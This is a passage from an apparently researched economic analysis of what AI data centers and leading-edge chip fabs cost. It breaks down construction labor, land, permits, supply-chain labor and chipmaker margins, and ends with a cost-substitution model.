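|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site labor | 1.2–2.4 | 0.6–1.4 | 1.8–3.8 | 4–9% |
| Land | 0.8 | under 0.1 | 0.8–0.9 | 2% |
| Soft costs | 1.6–2.7 | 0.9–1.7 | 2.5–4.4 | 6–10% |
| All three | 3.6–5.9 | 1.6–3.1 | 5.2–9.0 | 13–20% |
| Total capital cost | 38 | 3.3–6.1 | 41–44 | 100% |

The upper end may be a little too high, because some market quotes for gas plants probably already include financing. Epoch's $38 billion also omits most of the data center's soft costs, and adding them to the total would lower the combined share by about a point.

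Labor, land and soft costs make up almost half of what the gas plant and lines add to the total cost, compared with a tenth to a sixth of the data center's own cost. Their share is smaller in the data center because its cost also includes the chips.

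## Where does the money for a chip fab go?

A leading-edge chip fab costs more than $20 billion, and process tools account for 70% to 80% of that. A data center's costs split similarly, but a fab takes far more work to build. Site labor is probably 7% to 15% of a fab's capital cost, compared with 3% to 6% for a data center. In the United States, construction costs about twice as much as in Taiwan, and the whole project takes about twice as long.

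### The main estimates

The most widely repeated figures come from Exyte, a German company that designs and builds fabs. In a conference talk reported by Semiconductor Digest, Exyte executive Herbert Blaschitz put the capital cost of a large modern fab at over $20 billion. The facility accounts for $4 billion to $6 billion of that and takes 30 to 40 million hours of work to build. Its cleanroom covers 40,000 square meters and holds about 2,000 process tools.

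Other estimates of the split are close to Exyte's. The newsletter Construction Physics puts machines at 70% to 80% of the cost of a modern plant, according to Quartz. McKinsey Global Institute modeled a less advanced fab that makes 400,000 wafers of 28-nanometer chips a year. In that model, equipment is about 35% of the lifetime cost of a wafer and construction is 10% to 15%, so construction is 22% to 30% of the two combined.

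Construction makes up a larger share of Samsung's planned spending in Taylor, Texas. Quartz reports a budget of at least $17 billion, including $6 billion (35%) for construction. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey 2021), a paper for a Georgetown University research center, puts the share for the building and its supporting systems at 20% to 40%.

The newest plants cost more than $20 billion each. TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* puts the cost of building and equipping a 2-nanometer fab at $25 billion to $35 billion. The consultancy BCG estimated in 2023 that a fab opening in 2026 would cost $35 billion to $43 billion over ten years, but that total also includes materials, maintenance and electricity.

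### What the facility money buys

Very little of the money goes to concrete and steel. Exyte's example fab uses 785,000 cubic yards of concrete and 83,000 tons of reinforcing steel. At ballpark prices of $200 a cubic yard and $1,000 a ton, these come to about $240 million, or 4% to 6% of the facility's cost. Quartz reports that nearly two-thirds of a fab facility's cost is for services such as air handling, exhaust and water, compared with less than a fifth for a single-family home.

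Keeping the air clean is a large part of this because a speck of dust can ruin a chip. The cleanest rooms allow no more than ten virus-sized particles in a cubic meter of air, and their filters often cover the whole ceiling. In a typical Intel fab, three of the four levels, including a deck of fans, support the cleanroom, according to the American chipmaker's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works*.

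Fabs also rinse wafers repeatedly in ultrapure water, which comes from a treatment plant that removes almost all impurities. Estimates of a fab's daily use range from about five million gallons (VerWey) to ten million (Quartz). The treatment plant takes in 40% to 60% more water than the fab uses.

A fab's floor has to stay almost perfectly still because the machines print features only nanometers wide. The strictest standard limits vibration to 3.12 micrometers per second. Builders leave gaps between the slabs under sensitive tools and the rest of the structure, and they prefer sites away from highways and railways.

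Workers then connect the tools, a job known as hook-up. Each tool needs about 50 connections, including power, gases, chemicals, water and exhaust, so a fab with 2,000 tools needs about 100,000. (Semiconductor Digest gives the total as "over 50,000", which doesn't match its own figures.) The facility costs $100,000 to $150,000 per square meter of cleanroom.

### The cost of 30 to 40 million hours

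The table prices Exyte's hours at $70 to $100 each to cover pay, benefits, overtime and some supervision. Pay and benefits alone come to $52 to $84 an hour on data center sites. The percentages are shares of $20 billion.

| Hours of work | At $70 an hour | At $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | $2.1 billion (10.5%) | $3.0 billion (15%) |
| 40 million | $2.8 billion (14%) | $4.0 billion (20%) |

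The upper end of the range is hard to believe, because $4 billion of labor would use up most or all of the facility's budget. Even the middle of the range, 35 million hours at $85, comes to about $3 billion, or 60% of a $5 billion facility. That leaves $2 billion for the fans, filters, water plant, 5,600 miles of cable and everything else. By comparison, labor is 25% to 34% of construction work in Hawaii and 22% to 27% of the cost of a gas-fired power plant.

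The hours may include tool hook-up while the $4 billion to $6 billion doesn't, which could explain the mismatch, but the published accounts of Blaschitz's talk don't make this clear. Exyte also builds in many countries, so its facility cost may partly reflect Asian wages. At $40 an hour, 35 million hours would cost $1.4 billion, a much more plausible 28% of the facility cost.

Fabs need an unusual amount of pipework and wiring, so labor could reasonably be a third to a half of the facility's cost. That is $1.3 billion to $3.0 billion, or 7% to 15% of the fab's total cost. Doubling the hourly cost of site labor would raise the total by the same percentage. In a $30 billion fab with the same facility, labor's share would be only 4% to 10%, though a fab with more tools usually needs a bigger building.

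Hook-up can change the share by one or two percentage points. If each of the 100,000 connections takes one worker a 40-hour week, hook-up takes four million hours and costs $280 million to $400 million, up to 2% of the total. The toolmakers' own engineers do much of the assembly and calibration, and their pay is usually included in the price of the tool or a service contract.

Intel's figures allow a rough check of Exyte's range of hours. Intel says a typical fab costs about $10 billion and takes 6,000 construction workers three to five years. If 6,000 is the peak and the average is 42% of that, as in YazdanPanah's data center example, the fab takes 16 to 26 million hours. Doubling that for a $20 billion fab gives 31 to 52 million hours, so Exyte's range is reasonable. But Intel's Fab 42 in Arizona, which has slightly more tools than its typical fab, needed only a little over 4,000 workers,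 according to ENR, a construction magazine. With 4,000 workers, the same calculation gives 21 to 35 million hours for a $20 billion fab.

Job announcements are less useful because the hours of work they imply depend on how long each job lasts. Fortune (2025) reports that TSMC's Arizona project will create 40,000 construction jobs over four years, according to the governor's office. If the investment is $165 billion, that is about 40 million hours per $20 billion if every job lasts all four years, or 10 million if each lasts one year.

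By Exyte's figures, building a fab takes about 14,000 to 19,000 worker-years. A one-gigawatt data center takes 6,000 to 10,000 and costs nearly twice as much, so a dollar spent on a fab buys roughly four times as many hours of site work as one spent on a data center.

### Land, site works and soft costs

Land is cheap compared with everything else in a fab, even though chipmakers buy a lot of it. VerWey notes that Samsung's fab in Austin occupies 640 acres, and companies often buy more land than they need so they can expand. Intel's Arizona campus covers 700 acres and will have six fabs, or about 117 acres per fab.

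VerWey also reports that the Chinese company Tsinghua Unigroup paid 240 yuan per square meter for a fab site in Chengdu, while the official average for industrial land in similar cities was 724 yuan. At about seven yuan to the dollar, those prices are roughly $140,000 and $420,000 an acre. At those prices, land would cost $16 million to $49 million for a fab on 117 acres and $90 million to $270 million for one on 640 acres. Land is therefore between 0.1% and 1.3% of the cost of a $20 billion fab. Governments often sell sites to chipmakers at a discount, as Chengdu seems to have done, so the price a company pays can be less than the land is worth.

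Site works, such as earthmoving, piling, roads and drains, are part of the facility's cost. As a rule of thumb, they might be 5% to 10% of it, or $0.2 billion to $0.6 billion. That is 1% to 3% of the total cost, and some of it is labor already counted in the earlier estimate.

If soft costs, excluding contingency, were the same fraction of the facility's cost as in a data center, they would be 3% to 7% of a fab's total cost. Labor, land and soft costs together would then make up 9% to 24% of the total, compared with 9% to 16% for a data center. The 24% may be too high, because Exyte's $4 billion to $6 billion probably already includes some design work. However, the estimate leaves out interest on the tools, which would raise it.

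The direct cost of regulation is small. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said that Arizona had no established rules for many aspects of building a chip plant, so the company paid a team of experts to draw up 18,000 rules with local officials, at a cost of $35 million, according to The Star's *TSMC's US plant unlikely to get latest chip tech before Taiwan* (2025). That is less than 0.2% of the cost of a single $20 billion fab, and TSMC is building several.

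### The same fab in Taiwan

Chipmakers buy their tools from the same few companies wherever they build, so comparing the United States with Taiwan shows the effect of higher construction costs. Blaschitz says construction costs about twice as much in the United States as in Taiwan, while the tools cost about the same. McKinsey Global Institute also finds in its model that construction costs at least twice as much in the United States.

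The effect on the total depends on whether Exyte's $4 billion to $6 billion is the cost in the United States or in Taiwan. If it is the American cost, the same facility would cost $2 billion to $3 billion in Taiwan, and a $20 billion American fab would cost $17 billion to $18 billion there. The American fab would then be 11% to 18% more expensive. If it is the Taiwanese cost, a $20 billion fab in Taiwan would cost $24 billion to $26 billion in the United States, or 20% to 30% more.

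Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* puts the overall cost gap between Asia and the West at about 20%. It also says that construction is "at least 50 percent" more expensive in the West and that equipment is over 80% of the cost. Construction is therefore less than a fifth of the cost, so a 50% increase would raise the total by less than 10%. For the gap to reach 20%, construction would have to cost at least twice as much in the West.

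TSMC reports a far bigger difference. In July 2026 its finance chief, Wendell Huang, told CNBC that building fabs costs four to five times as much in the United States as in Taiwan, according to finanzen.at's *Weitere Milliarden für Arizona* (2026). He can't have meant the whole fab, given what the tools cost. If he meant the facility alone, a fab that costs $20 billion in Taiwan would cost $32 billion to $44 billion in Arizona.

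TSMC's budget doesn't seem to allow for that. Before the latest expansion, the company had committed $165 billion to six fabs, two packaging plants and a research center in Arizona. Even if all of that went to the fabs, it would be only $27.5 billion per fab, though the budget may leave out some later purchases of tools. Samsung's plan for Taylor also fits a smaller gap. It includes $6 billion of construction and $11 billion of machinery, or 55 cents of construction per dollar of machinery. At Exyte's shares, the figure for a fab is 25 to 43 cents, so construction at Taylor costs 1.3 to 2.2 times as much relative to machinery.

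Huang may have been describing only some of the work, or the first Arizona fab, where TSMC was learning to build in a new country. TSMC also has a reason to emphasize its costs, because it negotiates with the American government over subsidies and with customers over prices. The evidence better supports a factor of about two for construction.

Higher pay can explain only part of that. Doubling the cost of the facility adds $2 billion to $6 billion, while the entire site labor bill is $1.3 billion to $3.0 billion. McKinsey Global Institute finds that construction workers in Asia get more done, largely because they work longer hours. It also cites stricter American and European rules, which can require more expensive designs.

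Builders' experience also affects the cost. Blaschitz says that Taiwanese drawings leave out half the detail found on Western ones because the builders "do it every day". VerWey counts 22 new American fabs between 2010 and 2020, down from 55 in the 1990s, so McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs* exaggerates when it says that nobody had built fabs on a large scale in the United States for more than 20 years. According to TechSpot, TSMC had to bring half of its construction workers to Arizona from Texas, which added relocation costs to the wage bill.

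### How much of the delay comes from permits?

An American fab takes about 38 months to design, permit and build, twice as long as a Taiwanese one. The table gives Exyte's figures, as reported by Tom's Hardware in *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*.

| Region | Design and permits, months | Construction starts, month | Construction, months | Total, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
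| United States | 14–20 | 14 | 24 | 38 |
| Europe | 10–18 | 10 | 24 | 34 |
| Singapore and Malaysia | 7–15 | 7 | 16 | 23 |
| Taiwan | 6–13 | 6 | 13 | 19 |

American builders start work eight months later than Taiwanese ones and then take 11 months longer to finish. Permits can account for at most the eight-month delay in starting, or about 40% of the total gap, plus any time they add during construction. Their actual share is probably lower, since those eight months also include design.

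Historical data suggest that construction itself takes much longer in the United States than in Taiwan. VerWey measured the time from the start of construction to production for 635 new fabs around the world between 1990 and 2020. In the last decade of that period, American fabs took an average of 918 days, nine months longer than the Taiwanese average of 642. His measure leaves out permits and design work before construction. The exact gap is uncertain because the American average covers only 22 fabs and the two countries build different kinds of fabs.

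Fabs go up faster in Taiwan than in the United States partly because Taiwanese crews work around the clock, which American crews generally don't. This shortens the schedule without reducing the total hours of work, which is one reason the difference in construction time needn't match the difference in labor cost.

Writers disagree about how much regulation slows construction. An article in American Affairs, a policy journal, blames slow American construction mainly on regulation, particularly the Clean Air Act. VerWey cites a 2017 White House report that found air permits for some large projects can take 12 to 18 months. But McKinsey Global Institute thinks permitting adds only "a few months", partly because companies can obtain some permits during construction.

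VerWey's data count against the American Affairs argument. In the 1990s, American fabs took 665 days and Taiwanese fabs 610, a gap of less than two months. Congress last overhauled the Clean Air Act in 1990, so the law alone can't explain why the gap later grew to nine months. But regulators have since tightened standards under the Act, and fabs have become larger and more complex.

Permits can also delay work after construction starts. TechSpot reports that Wei said "every step requires a permit" in Arizona and that the work then takes at least twice as long as in Taiwan. *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) estimates that permitting takes about twice as long in the United States as in Taiwan, where the government sets a maximum time for some approvals. Builders can book crews and tools around a predictable deadline.

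When Wei discussed the next stage of the Arizona project with President Trump, he said that finishing another $100 billion of construction in five years would be "very, very difficult" because of a shortage of skilled workers, according to Fortune (2025).

### What the American exemption changed

The 2022 CHIPS Act offered subsidies for American fabs, but accepting one risked delaying the project. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires an environmental review of major federal actions, so a federal grant might trigger a review that a privately funded fab could often avoid. VerWey cites a White House study of 1,276 full environmental impact statements, which took 4.5 years on average. That average includes many kinds of project, so it is a poor forecast for a fab on an industrial site, but a long review was still a serious risk for companies trying to open within a few years.

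On October 2, 2024, President Biden signed a law exempting certain chip projects from NEPA (The White House, 2024). According to TechSpot, a project qualifies if construction began by the end of 2024, if the federal support is a loan or loan guarantee, or if federal funding is no more than 10% of the project's cost. The exemption removed a delay that the government's own subsidies might have caused.

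It left in place state and local approvals and the air and water permits that other laws require. Environmental groups still thought it went too far. According to Bloomberg Law's *Semiconductor Plant Permit Carveouts Stoke Environmental Worries* (2024), the Sierra Club's Harry Manin warned that communities might have to rely on promises in contracts between chipmakers and the government, and those promises don't always appear.

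Projects that needed other approvals still faced delays. Tom's Hardware's *CHIPS Act beneficiaries 'mired in NIMBY fights and two-year permits'* reports that environmental reviews and local protests had kept Micron in New York, Amkor in Arizona and SK hynix in Indiana from starting construction on their plants. It estimates that delay costs $5 million a day. The capital charge on a finished $20 billion fab is similar, about $5.5 million a day at 10% a year. Before construction starts, though, most of the loss would have to come from missed sales.

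A flexible permit can save time without weakening pollution limits. Intel's fab in Aloha, Oregon, had an air permit that capped total emissions and let the company change equipment as long as it stayed under the cap. VerWey reports that Intel made 150 to 200 changes under this permit, each of which might otherwise have needed a new review, and saved hundreds of business days. BCG estimates that expanding or refitting an existing plant also saves one to two years.

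### The tools' share over time

Fabs have become much more expensive, but spending on the facility has grown along with spending on the tools. According to Quartz, a fab cost about $4 million in the early 1970s and $14 billion by 2015, so the cost doubled roughly every four years. The industry calls this trend Rock's Law. It covers only the total cost, so it can't be used to work out how much of the money went on tools in the 1980s.

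The facility's cost has certainly risen a great deal. At 20% to 30% of the total, the 2015 fab's facility cost $2.8 billion to $4.2 billion, at least 700 times as much as an entire fab in the early 1970s. Consumer prices rose only about sixfold over that period. Rising wages explain a small part of the increase, and the rest comes from much larger buildings with far stricter requirements for air, water and vibration.

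Even a big shift in spending towards tools would need only a small difference in growth rates. Suppose, for illustration, that tools made up half the cost in the early 1970s and three-quarters in 2015. Spending on tools would then have grown 22% a year and spending on facilities 19%.

Recent estimates show no clear trend in tools' share of a fab's cost. VerWey's 2021 range implies 60% to 80%, Samsung's plan for Taylor implies 65%, and Exyte's more recent figures imply 70% to 80% or slightly more. McKinsey Global Institute's model implies 70% to 78%, even though it describes 28-nanometer technology, which entered mass production around 2011. The differences between the sources are larger than any change over these few years.

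New lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on wafers, could raise the tools' share of a fab's cost. Lithography machines account for about 20% of the total. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced ones, charges about $380 million for its newest model, compared with $183 million for the previous generation, Quartz reports. If all of a fab's lithography machines cost twice as much and nothing else changed, its total cost would rise by 20% and the facility's share would fall from 25% to 21%.

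In practice the building would probably change too. BCG notes that each new generation of chips has typically needed 5% to 15% more mask layers, the patterns that a fab prints on a wafer. More layers require more process steps, more tools and a larger cleanroom to hold them, so better chips have tended to require more construction work per fab.

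## How much labor is hidden inside the chips and machines?

Labor across all stages of production probably makes up between a third and just under half of the capital cost of an AI data center, compared with 3% to 6% for workers on site. The difference is embodied labor, which a developer's budget lists as equipment. It is the work of everyone who designed the chips, ran the fabs, assembled the servers and wound the transformer coils.

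Labor's share of the cost would be higher if the companies that supply AI chips made less profit. Bernstein estimates that Nvidia's gross profit, its sales minus the direct cost of its products, is about 29% of a data center's capital cost, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. That profit raises the price of the data center but represents little labor or material.

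### Adding up the labor in a supply chain

A server maker buys power supplies from a company that bought copper from a smelter, which bought ore from a mine. Each company's payroll covers only its own stage. Economists add up the stages with input-output tables, which show how much each industry buys from every other industry. The calculation uses three ingredients:

- l is a row of numbers, one for each industry, giving the labor cost in a dollar of its output.
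- A is a square grid. The entry in row i and column j is the amount industry j spends on industry i's products to make a dollar of its own output.
- I is the identity matrix, a grid with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It does the job of the number 1.

The total labor in a dollar of each industry's product is then:

l(I − A)⁻¹

The inverse is shorthand for the endless sum l + lA + lA² + lA³ + … The first term is the industry's own labor, the second is its suppliers' labor, and the third is the labor of their suppliers. The terms shrink quickly because each industry spends only part of every dollar on purchases.

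Suppose an economy has only two industries, with these invented figures for each dollar of output:

| Per dollar of output | Electronics | Machinery |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases of electronics | 0 | $0.40 |
| Purchases of machinery | $0.50 | 0 |
| Pay | $0.10 | $0.20 |
| Profit, depreciation and taxes | $0.40 | $0.40 |

Here l is (0.10, 0.20), and the top two rows of the table are A. The first column of the inverse of I − A is 1.25 and 0.625, so the economy must produce $1.25 of electronics and $0.625 of machinery to deliver a dollar of electronics to a final buyer. That production takes 0.10 × 1.25 + 0.20 × 0.625, or 25 cents, of labor, even though the electronics industry's own payroll is only 10 cents per dollar of output.

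Adding up the pay from the endless rounds of production gives the same answer. Electronics workers earn 10 cents, and the workers who make the 50 cents of machinery earn another 10 cents. Making that machinery takes 20 cents of electronics, whose makers earn 2 cents. Making those electronics takes 10 cents of machinery, whose makers earn another 2 cents. The later rounds bring the total to 25 cents.

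(Standard tables leave something out here. They treat a machine that lasts for years as an investment rather than a purchase, so the labor that built a fab's process tools ends up inside the chipmaker's profit and depreciation. Analysts can add it back by treating depreciation as another purchase, which matters a lot for an industry as dependent on expensive tools as chipmaking.)

### Labor shares by industry

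An industry's value added is its sales minus its purchases from other industries. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the American national accounts, divides it into employees' pay, taxes, and a surplus that includes profit and depreciation. Every purchase eventually breaks down into some industry's value added, so labor's share of a product's price is an average of the labor shares of the industries in its supply chain, weighted by the value each adds. In the example, pay is 20% of value added in electronics and 33% in machinery, and the 25% labor share lies between them.

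Employees in American computer and electronics manufacturing earned $180.0 billion in 2021, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Compensation of employees* (2025). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nominal output and input relationships for computer and electronic products* puts the industry's value added at $314 billion, so labor's share was 57%. The exact percentage is uncertain because the figures come from different editions of the accounts. They do seem compatible, since the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* (2025) and the labor bureau both put value added in 1997 at $195 billion.

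The industry also bought $38 billion of inputs from other industries in 2021. Adding those to value added gives $352 billion of output, and pay for the industry's own workers is 51% of that. If labor is about 55% of the purchased inputs, a little more than its share of the American economy as a whole, those inputs add another 6 percentage points. A dollar of American electronics therefore contains about 57 cents of labor.

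Labor's share varies a lot, mostly because profits do. Pay rose from 67% of the industry's value added in 2000 to 79% in 2001, based on the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Compensation of employees* (2026). The share rose because sales fell faster than payrolls after the dot-com boom ended, not because electronics workers had become more important to production.

Pay is roughly 60% to 70% of value added in American construction, machinery and electrical equipment. It is much lower further up the supply chain. In mining other than oil and gas, it has averaged about 32%, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Components of Value Added by Industry as a Percentage of Value Added* (2024). Chipmakers' published profits put an upper limit on labor's share. TSMC's operating profit was 58.7% of its sales in the third quarter of 2026, so labor would have been 41% of its value added even if it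 had spent everything else on pay. The true share must be far lower, because TSMC also pays for tools, chemicals and electricity.

### Why American tables fit AI hardware badly

The American tables describe American production, but most AI processors come from Taiwan, much of the memory from Korea and the most advanced lithography machines from the Netherlands. Carpinelli and colleagues found in trade data for 2025 that even the finished servers come largely from Mexico and Vietnam. Applying the American 57% to these goods assumes that foreign producers divide their income between workers and owners as American producers do. The percentage also doesn't show how many people are involved, since a dollar of wages buys many more hours of work in Vietnam than in California.

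Old tables can also be badly wrong about how much an industry buys from others. In 1997, American electronics makers spent 51 cents of each dollar of output on goods and services from other industries. By 2021 they spent 11 cents, probably in part because the assembly plants that bought so many parts had moved abroad. Labor shares also go out of date quickly. In the 1992 table *Input Components by Industry*, pay is 63% of value added in metal-ore mining, about twice the more recent average for mining, although the categories differ slightly.

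The categories are also broad. "Computer and electronic products" includes thermostats and medical scanners as well as AI chips. Few thermostat makers earn margins close to Nvidia's, so the industry average greatly overstates the labor in a dollar spent on GPUs.

### Following an accelerator dollar

Company accounts show more clearly where the money for AI chips goes. Four companies represent four stages of the supply chain: Nvidia for design, TSMC for manufacturing, SK hynix of Korea for high-bandwidth memory, and ASML for tools. Gross margin is the share of sales left after the direct cost of making the product. Operating margin is the share left after research, sales and administration are also paid for.

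The figures in the table come from Nvidia, The Tribune's *TSMC Q3 (July- Sep) profit jumps 68.7% to USD 23.9 billion* (2026), SK hynix (2026) and RTTNews' *ASML Q3 Profit Surges, Lifts FY26 Outlook; Warns About Supply Constraints* (2026). SK hynix's 2025 margin comes from its results announcement from the year before. Its gross margin entry is a lower bound, because gross margin can't be less than operating margin.

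| Company | Gross margin, autumn 2026 | Operating margin, autumn 2026 | Operating margin, a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (designer) | 74.8% | 67% | 63% |
| TSMC (foundry) | 66.4% | 58.7% | 51% |
| SK hynix (memory) | over 80% | 80% | 47% |
| ASML (tools) | 57.5% | 44.4% | 32.8% |

Bernstein's breakdown dates from late 2025, so this calculation uses Nvidia's older margins. At that time, Nvidia earned a gross profit of about 73 cents on each dollar customers spent on GPUs. It spent 10 of those cents on research, sales and administration and kept 63 as operating profit. The other 27 cents went to suppliers. Bernstein's figures imply that foundries and memory makers received roughly 8 cents each, which leaves about 11 for packaging, circuit boards, testing and assembly.

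At TSMC's margins, the foundry's 8 cents included 4 cents of operating profit and about 3 cents for making the wafers. The memory maker's 8 cents also included nearly 4 cents of profit. Together, the three companies' operating profits made up 71 cents of the dollar. The remaining 29 cents covered all the wages, materials, electricity and tools in the supply chain, along with every other company's profits.

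The toolmakers' share is harder to estimate. Part of the 3 cents spent on wafers is depreciation on tools, and if that part is half, about half a cent would be profit at ASML's margin. Bernstein estimates that toolmakers receive 3% to 4% of a data center's capital cost, or 7 to 9 cents for each dollar of GPUs, which is more than the foundry spends on making the wafers. Both figures can be right because chipmakers are now buying many tools that will take years to pay for themselves.

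### Profit as a price signal

Margins have since risen at all four companies, most of all in memory. SK hynix's revenue was 328% higher than a year earlier and its operating profit 632% higher (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). Its costs rose only 63%, from 13.1 trillion to 21.3 trillion won. Much of the extra revenue came from higher prices. The average price of its DRAM, the main type of computer memory, rose by a percentage in the high 20s in one quarter (Hardwareluxx, 2026, *SK hynix weiter mit historischen Umsatz- und Gewinnrekorden*). In the slump of 2022, SK hynix's operating margin was 15% (Park, *'Earnings Shock' SK Hynix Q3 Operating Profit Down 60%*).

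Some of the profit may be moving from Nvidia to its suppliers. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to 71–72% next quarter, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). Its commitments to buy supplies and capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mainly because of long-term memory contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

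Part of this profit is a premium that buyers pay because the supply chain can't expand quickly, and slow construction is one reason it can't. If competitors could open a fab in six months, an 80% margin wouldn't last long. SK hynix expects demand for memory to exceed supply through 2030, partly because new factories take so long to build. ASML expects its planned output for 2027 and 2028 to fall short of demand, even after a 30% increase in capacity for 2028, according to International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026).

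### Site labor's share without the profit

At Epoch's capital cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, Bernstein's 29% share for Nvidia's gross profit is about $11 billion. Subtracting all of it would remove too much, because gross profit also covers the pay of the engineers who design the chips. Research, sales and administration took 14% of Nvidia's gross profit in the autumn of 2025. Subtracting only the other 86%, which is Nvidia's operating profit, lowers the data center's cost by $9.5 billion per gigawatt.

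The table uses the earlier estimate of $1.2 billion to $2.4 billion for site labor. The second row uses Bernstein's figure of a 19% saving from custom chips, whose suppliers earn gross margins of around 50%.

| Basis | Capital cost, $ billion per GW | Site labor's share |
|---|---|---|
| Market prices | 38.0 | 3.2–6.3% |
| Custom chips at lower margins | 30.8 | 3.9–7.8% |
| Without Nvidia's operating profit | 28.5 | 4.2–8.4% |
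| Without Nvidia's gross profit | 27.0 | 4.4–8.9% |

Removing Nvidia's gross profit from the total cost raises site labor's share by about a third to two-fifths, though the crews do the same work. The effect could be somewhat larger, because IT equipment is a bigger part of Epoch's total than of Bernstein's. If that profit is half of the IT cost, as Bernstein's figures imply, removing it cuts Epoch's estimate by $13 billion and brings site labor to between 5% and 10% of what remains.

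The custom-chip row is the most useful of the four because someone could actually buy that data center. No one can buy Nvidia's chips without paying Nvidia a profit, and investors wouldn't fund chip designers who earned nothing. Some return on capital and the risk that a design fails are also real costs of making chips. The two bottom rows therefore show the limit of what competition could do.

Memory prices alone can have a similar effect. By Bernstein's 2026 estimate, a gigawatt of Vera Rubin racks contains about $11.4 billion of memory and storage. If all the suppliers earn SK hynix's 80% operating margin, about $9 billion of that is profit, or 19% of the data center's cost. At the previous year's margin of 47%, the same parts would sell for about $4.3 billion. The data center would then cost $40 billion instead of $47 billion, and site labor's share of the cost would rise by roughly 0.4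 to 0.9 percentage points. This is a rough illustration, because SK hynix's margin covers everything it sells and Bernstein's prices are a forecast for 2027.

### Total labor per dollar

Separating out Nvidia's gross profit allows a rough estimate of all the labor in a $38 billion data center. The table uses an assumed labor share of 50% to 60% of the price for facility equipment and materials. This is a little below labor's share of value added in American machinery because the supply chain also includes industries like mining. For IT spending other than that profit, the range is 35% to 57%. The upper figure is labor's share in American electronics, and the lower is an assumption that allows for high margins at other suppliers.

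| Spending | $ billion per GW | Labor's part | Labor, $ billion per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site labor | 1.2–2.4 | All | 1.2–2.4 |
| Facility equipment and materials | 9–10 | 50–60% | About 5 |
| Land | 0.8 | None | 0 |
| Nvidia's gross profit | 11 | 10–14% | 1.1–1.5 |
| Other IT spending | 15 | 35–57% | 5–9 |
| Total | 38 | | 12–18 |

The total is 33% to 47% of the capital cost, seven to ten times the site labor. Applying the American electronics industry's labor share to all IT equipment would give a total above 50%, mostly because it would count Nvidia's profits as labor.

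The estimate is probably good enough to show that people elsewhere do most of the work behind a data center. It can't support a more precise claim, because most of its uncertainty comes from the assumed range for other IT spending.

### Which of the hidden labor is slow?

Very little of the work takes place inside a running data center. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that American data center staff cost $0.38 billion in 2025, when AI computing was worth $219 billion. They describe AI as an island that has to import its chips and buildings from the human economy. How soon AI could do without the people who make those imports depends on whether their work is cognitive or physical, because Korinek and McKelvey expect AI to take over cognitive work first and physical work later, as robots become more capable.

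Chip design, process research and software belong to the first group. Unlike other labor, this work doesn't have to grow in step with output, because a design needs to be finished only once, however many copies a fab makes. Nvidia's spending on research, sales and administration rose 57% in a year while its revenue rose 103%, so that spending fell from 10% of revenue to 8%. The share also fell at TSMC and ASML from the year before. If demand for data centers doubled, Nvidia wouldn't need twice as many designers, but a developer building two campuses at once instead of one would need about twice as many electricians.

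Cheaper design work might not make chips much cheaper either. If AI did all of Nvidia's desk work for free, Nvidia would save at most 8 cents per dollar of sales, and it could keep the saving as profit as long as customers were competing for its chips. The larger benefit would probably come from better designs, which would give more computing for the same money.

Factory work is harder to classify, but most of it in the supply chain probably still belongs in Baumol's fast-improving sector. Machines already do most of the work in a fab, including moving wafers between tools. Assembling servers and winding large transformers still take a lot of manual labor, but workers do it indoors, at fixed stations, and make similar products repeatedly. A robot could do that much more easily than it could work in a half-built cooling plant.

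The slowest hidden labor is the on-site work of building the factories. Bernstein puts toolmakers' receipts at $1 billion to $1.2 billion per gigawatt of data center. If tools are 70% to 80% of the cost of a fab, the fab capacity behind a gigawatt costs $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion. At 7% to 15% of that cost, site labor comes to $0.1 billion to $0.3 billion. Adding this to the data center's site labor bill raises it by roughly a tenth. The true figure may be lower, since a fab keeps making chips for other data centers for many years.

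Electricians and pipefitters also built the server plants, transformer works and copper smelters, but each of those serves many customers, so building it adds very little labor per data center. The site labor bill therefore already includes nearly all of the slow labor, as long as the supply chain isn't expanding much. But when chip output has to grow quickly, new fabs are needed, and each takes 14,000 to 19,000 worker-years of labor before it sells its first wafer.

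## What happens to the shares if chips and machines keep getting cheaper?

Site labor, land and soft costs make up between a tenth and a sixth of a data center's cost. If chips became much cheaper and nothing else changed, that share would grow, and each further fall in chip prices would reduce the total by less. How fast this happens depends on how far builders can substitute cheap inputs for expensive ones, and on whether a megawatt of chips or a given amount of computing is getting cheaper. The calculations below assume that builders can buy any amount of labor, land and approvals at the going price.

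### A formula for the cost

Economists usually describe this kind of trade-off with a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, formula:

new cost / old cost = [s·k^(1−σ) + (1−s)·g^(−(1−σ))]^(1/(1−σ))

- s is the slow inputs' share of the cost at the start.
- k is the factor by which the price of slow inputs rises. If wages triple, k is 3.
- g is the factor by which fast inputs get cheaper. If machines fall to a tenth of their old price, g is 10.
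- σ is the elasticity of substitution. If slow inputs become 1% more expensive relative to fast ones, builders use about σ% less of them for each unit of fast input.

When σ is 0, the plant uses machines and labor in fixed proportions, and the formula simplifies to s·k + (1−s)/g. For the earlier plant, with 95 of machines and 5 of labor, the cost again falls to 24.5% of the original when wages triple and machine prices drop to a tenth. If σ is 0.3, the builder uses more machinery and less labor, and the cost falls to 17.7%.

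The formula divides by zero when σ is exactly 1, but as σ approaches 1 the result approaches k^s·g^(−(1−s)), which can fall without limit. If σ is above 1, slow inputs take a smaller share of the cost as they become relatively more expensive. Baumol's cost disease therefore occurs only if σ is below 1.

### How cheap can the plant get?

With σ below 1, the exponent on g is negative, so the second term inside the brackets vanishes as g grows. What remains is [s·k^(1−σ)]^(1/(1−σ)), or:

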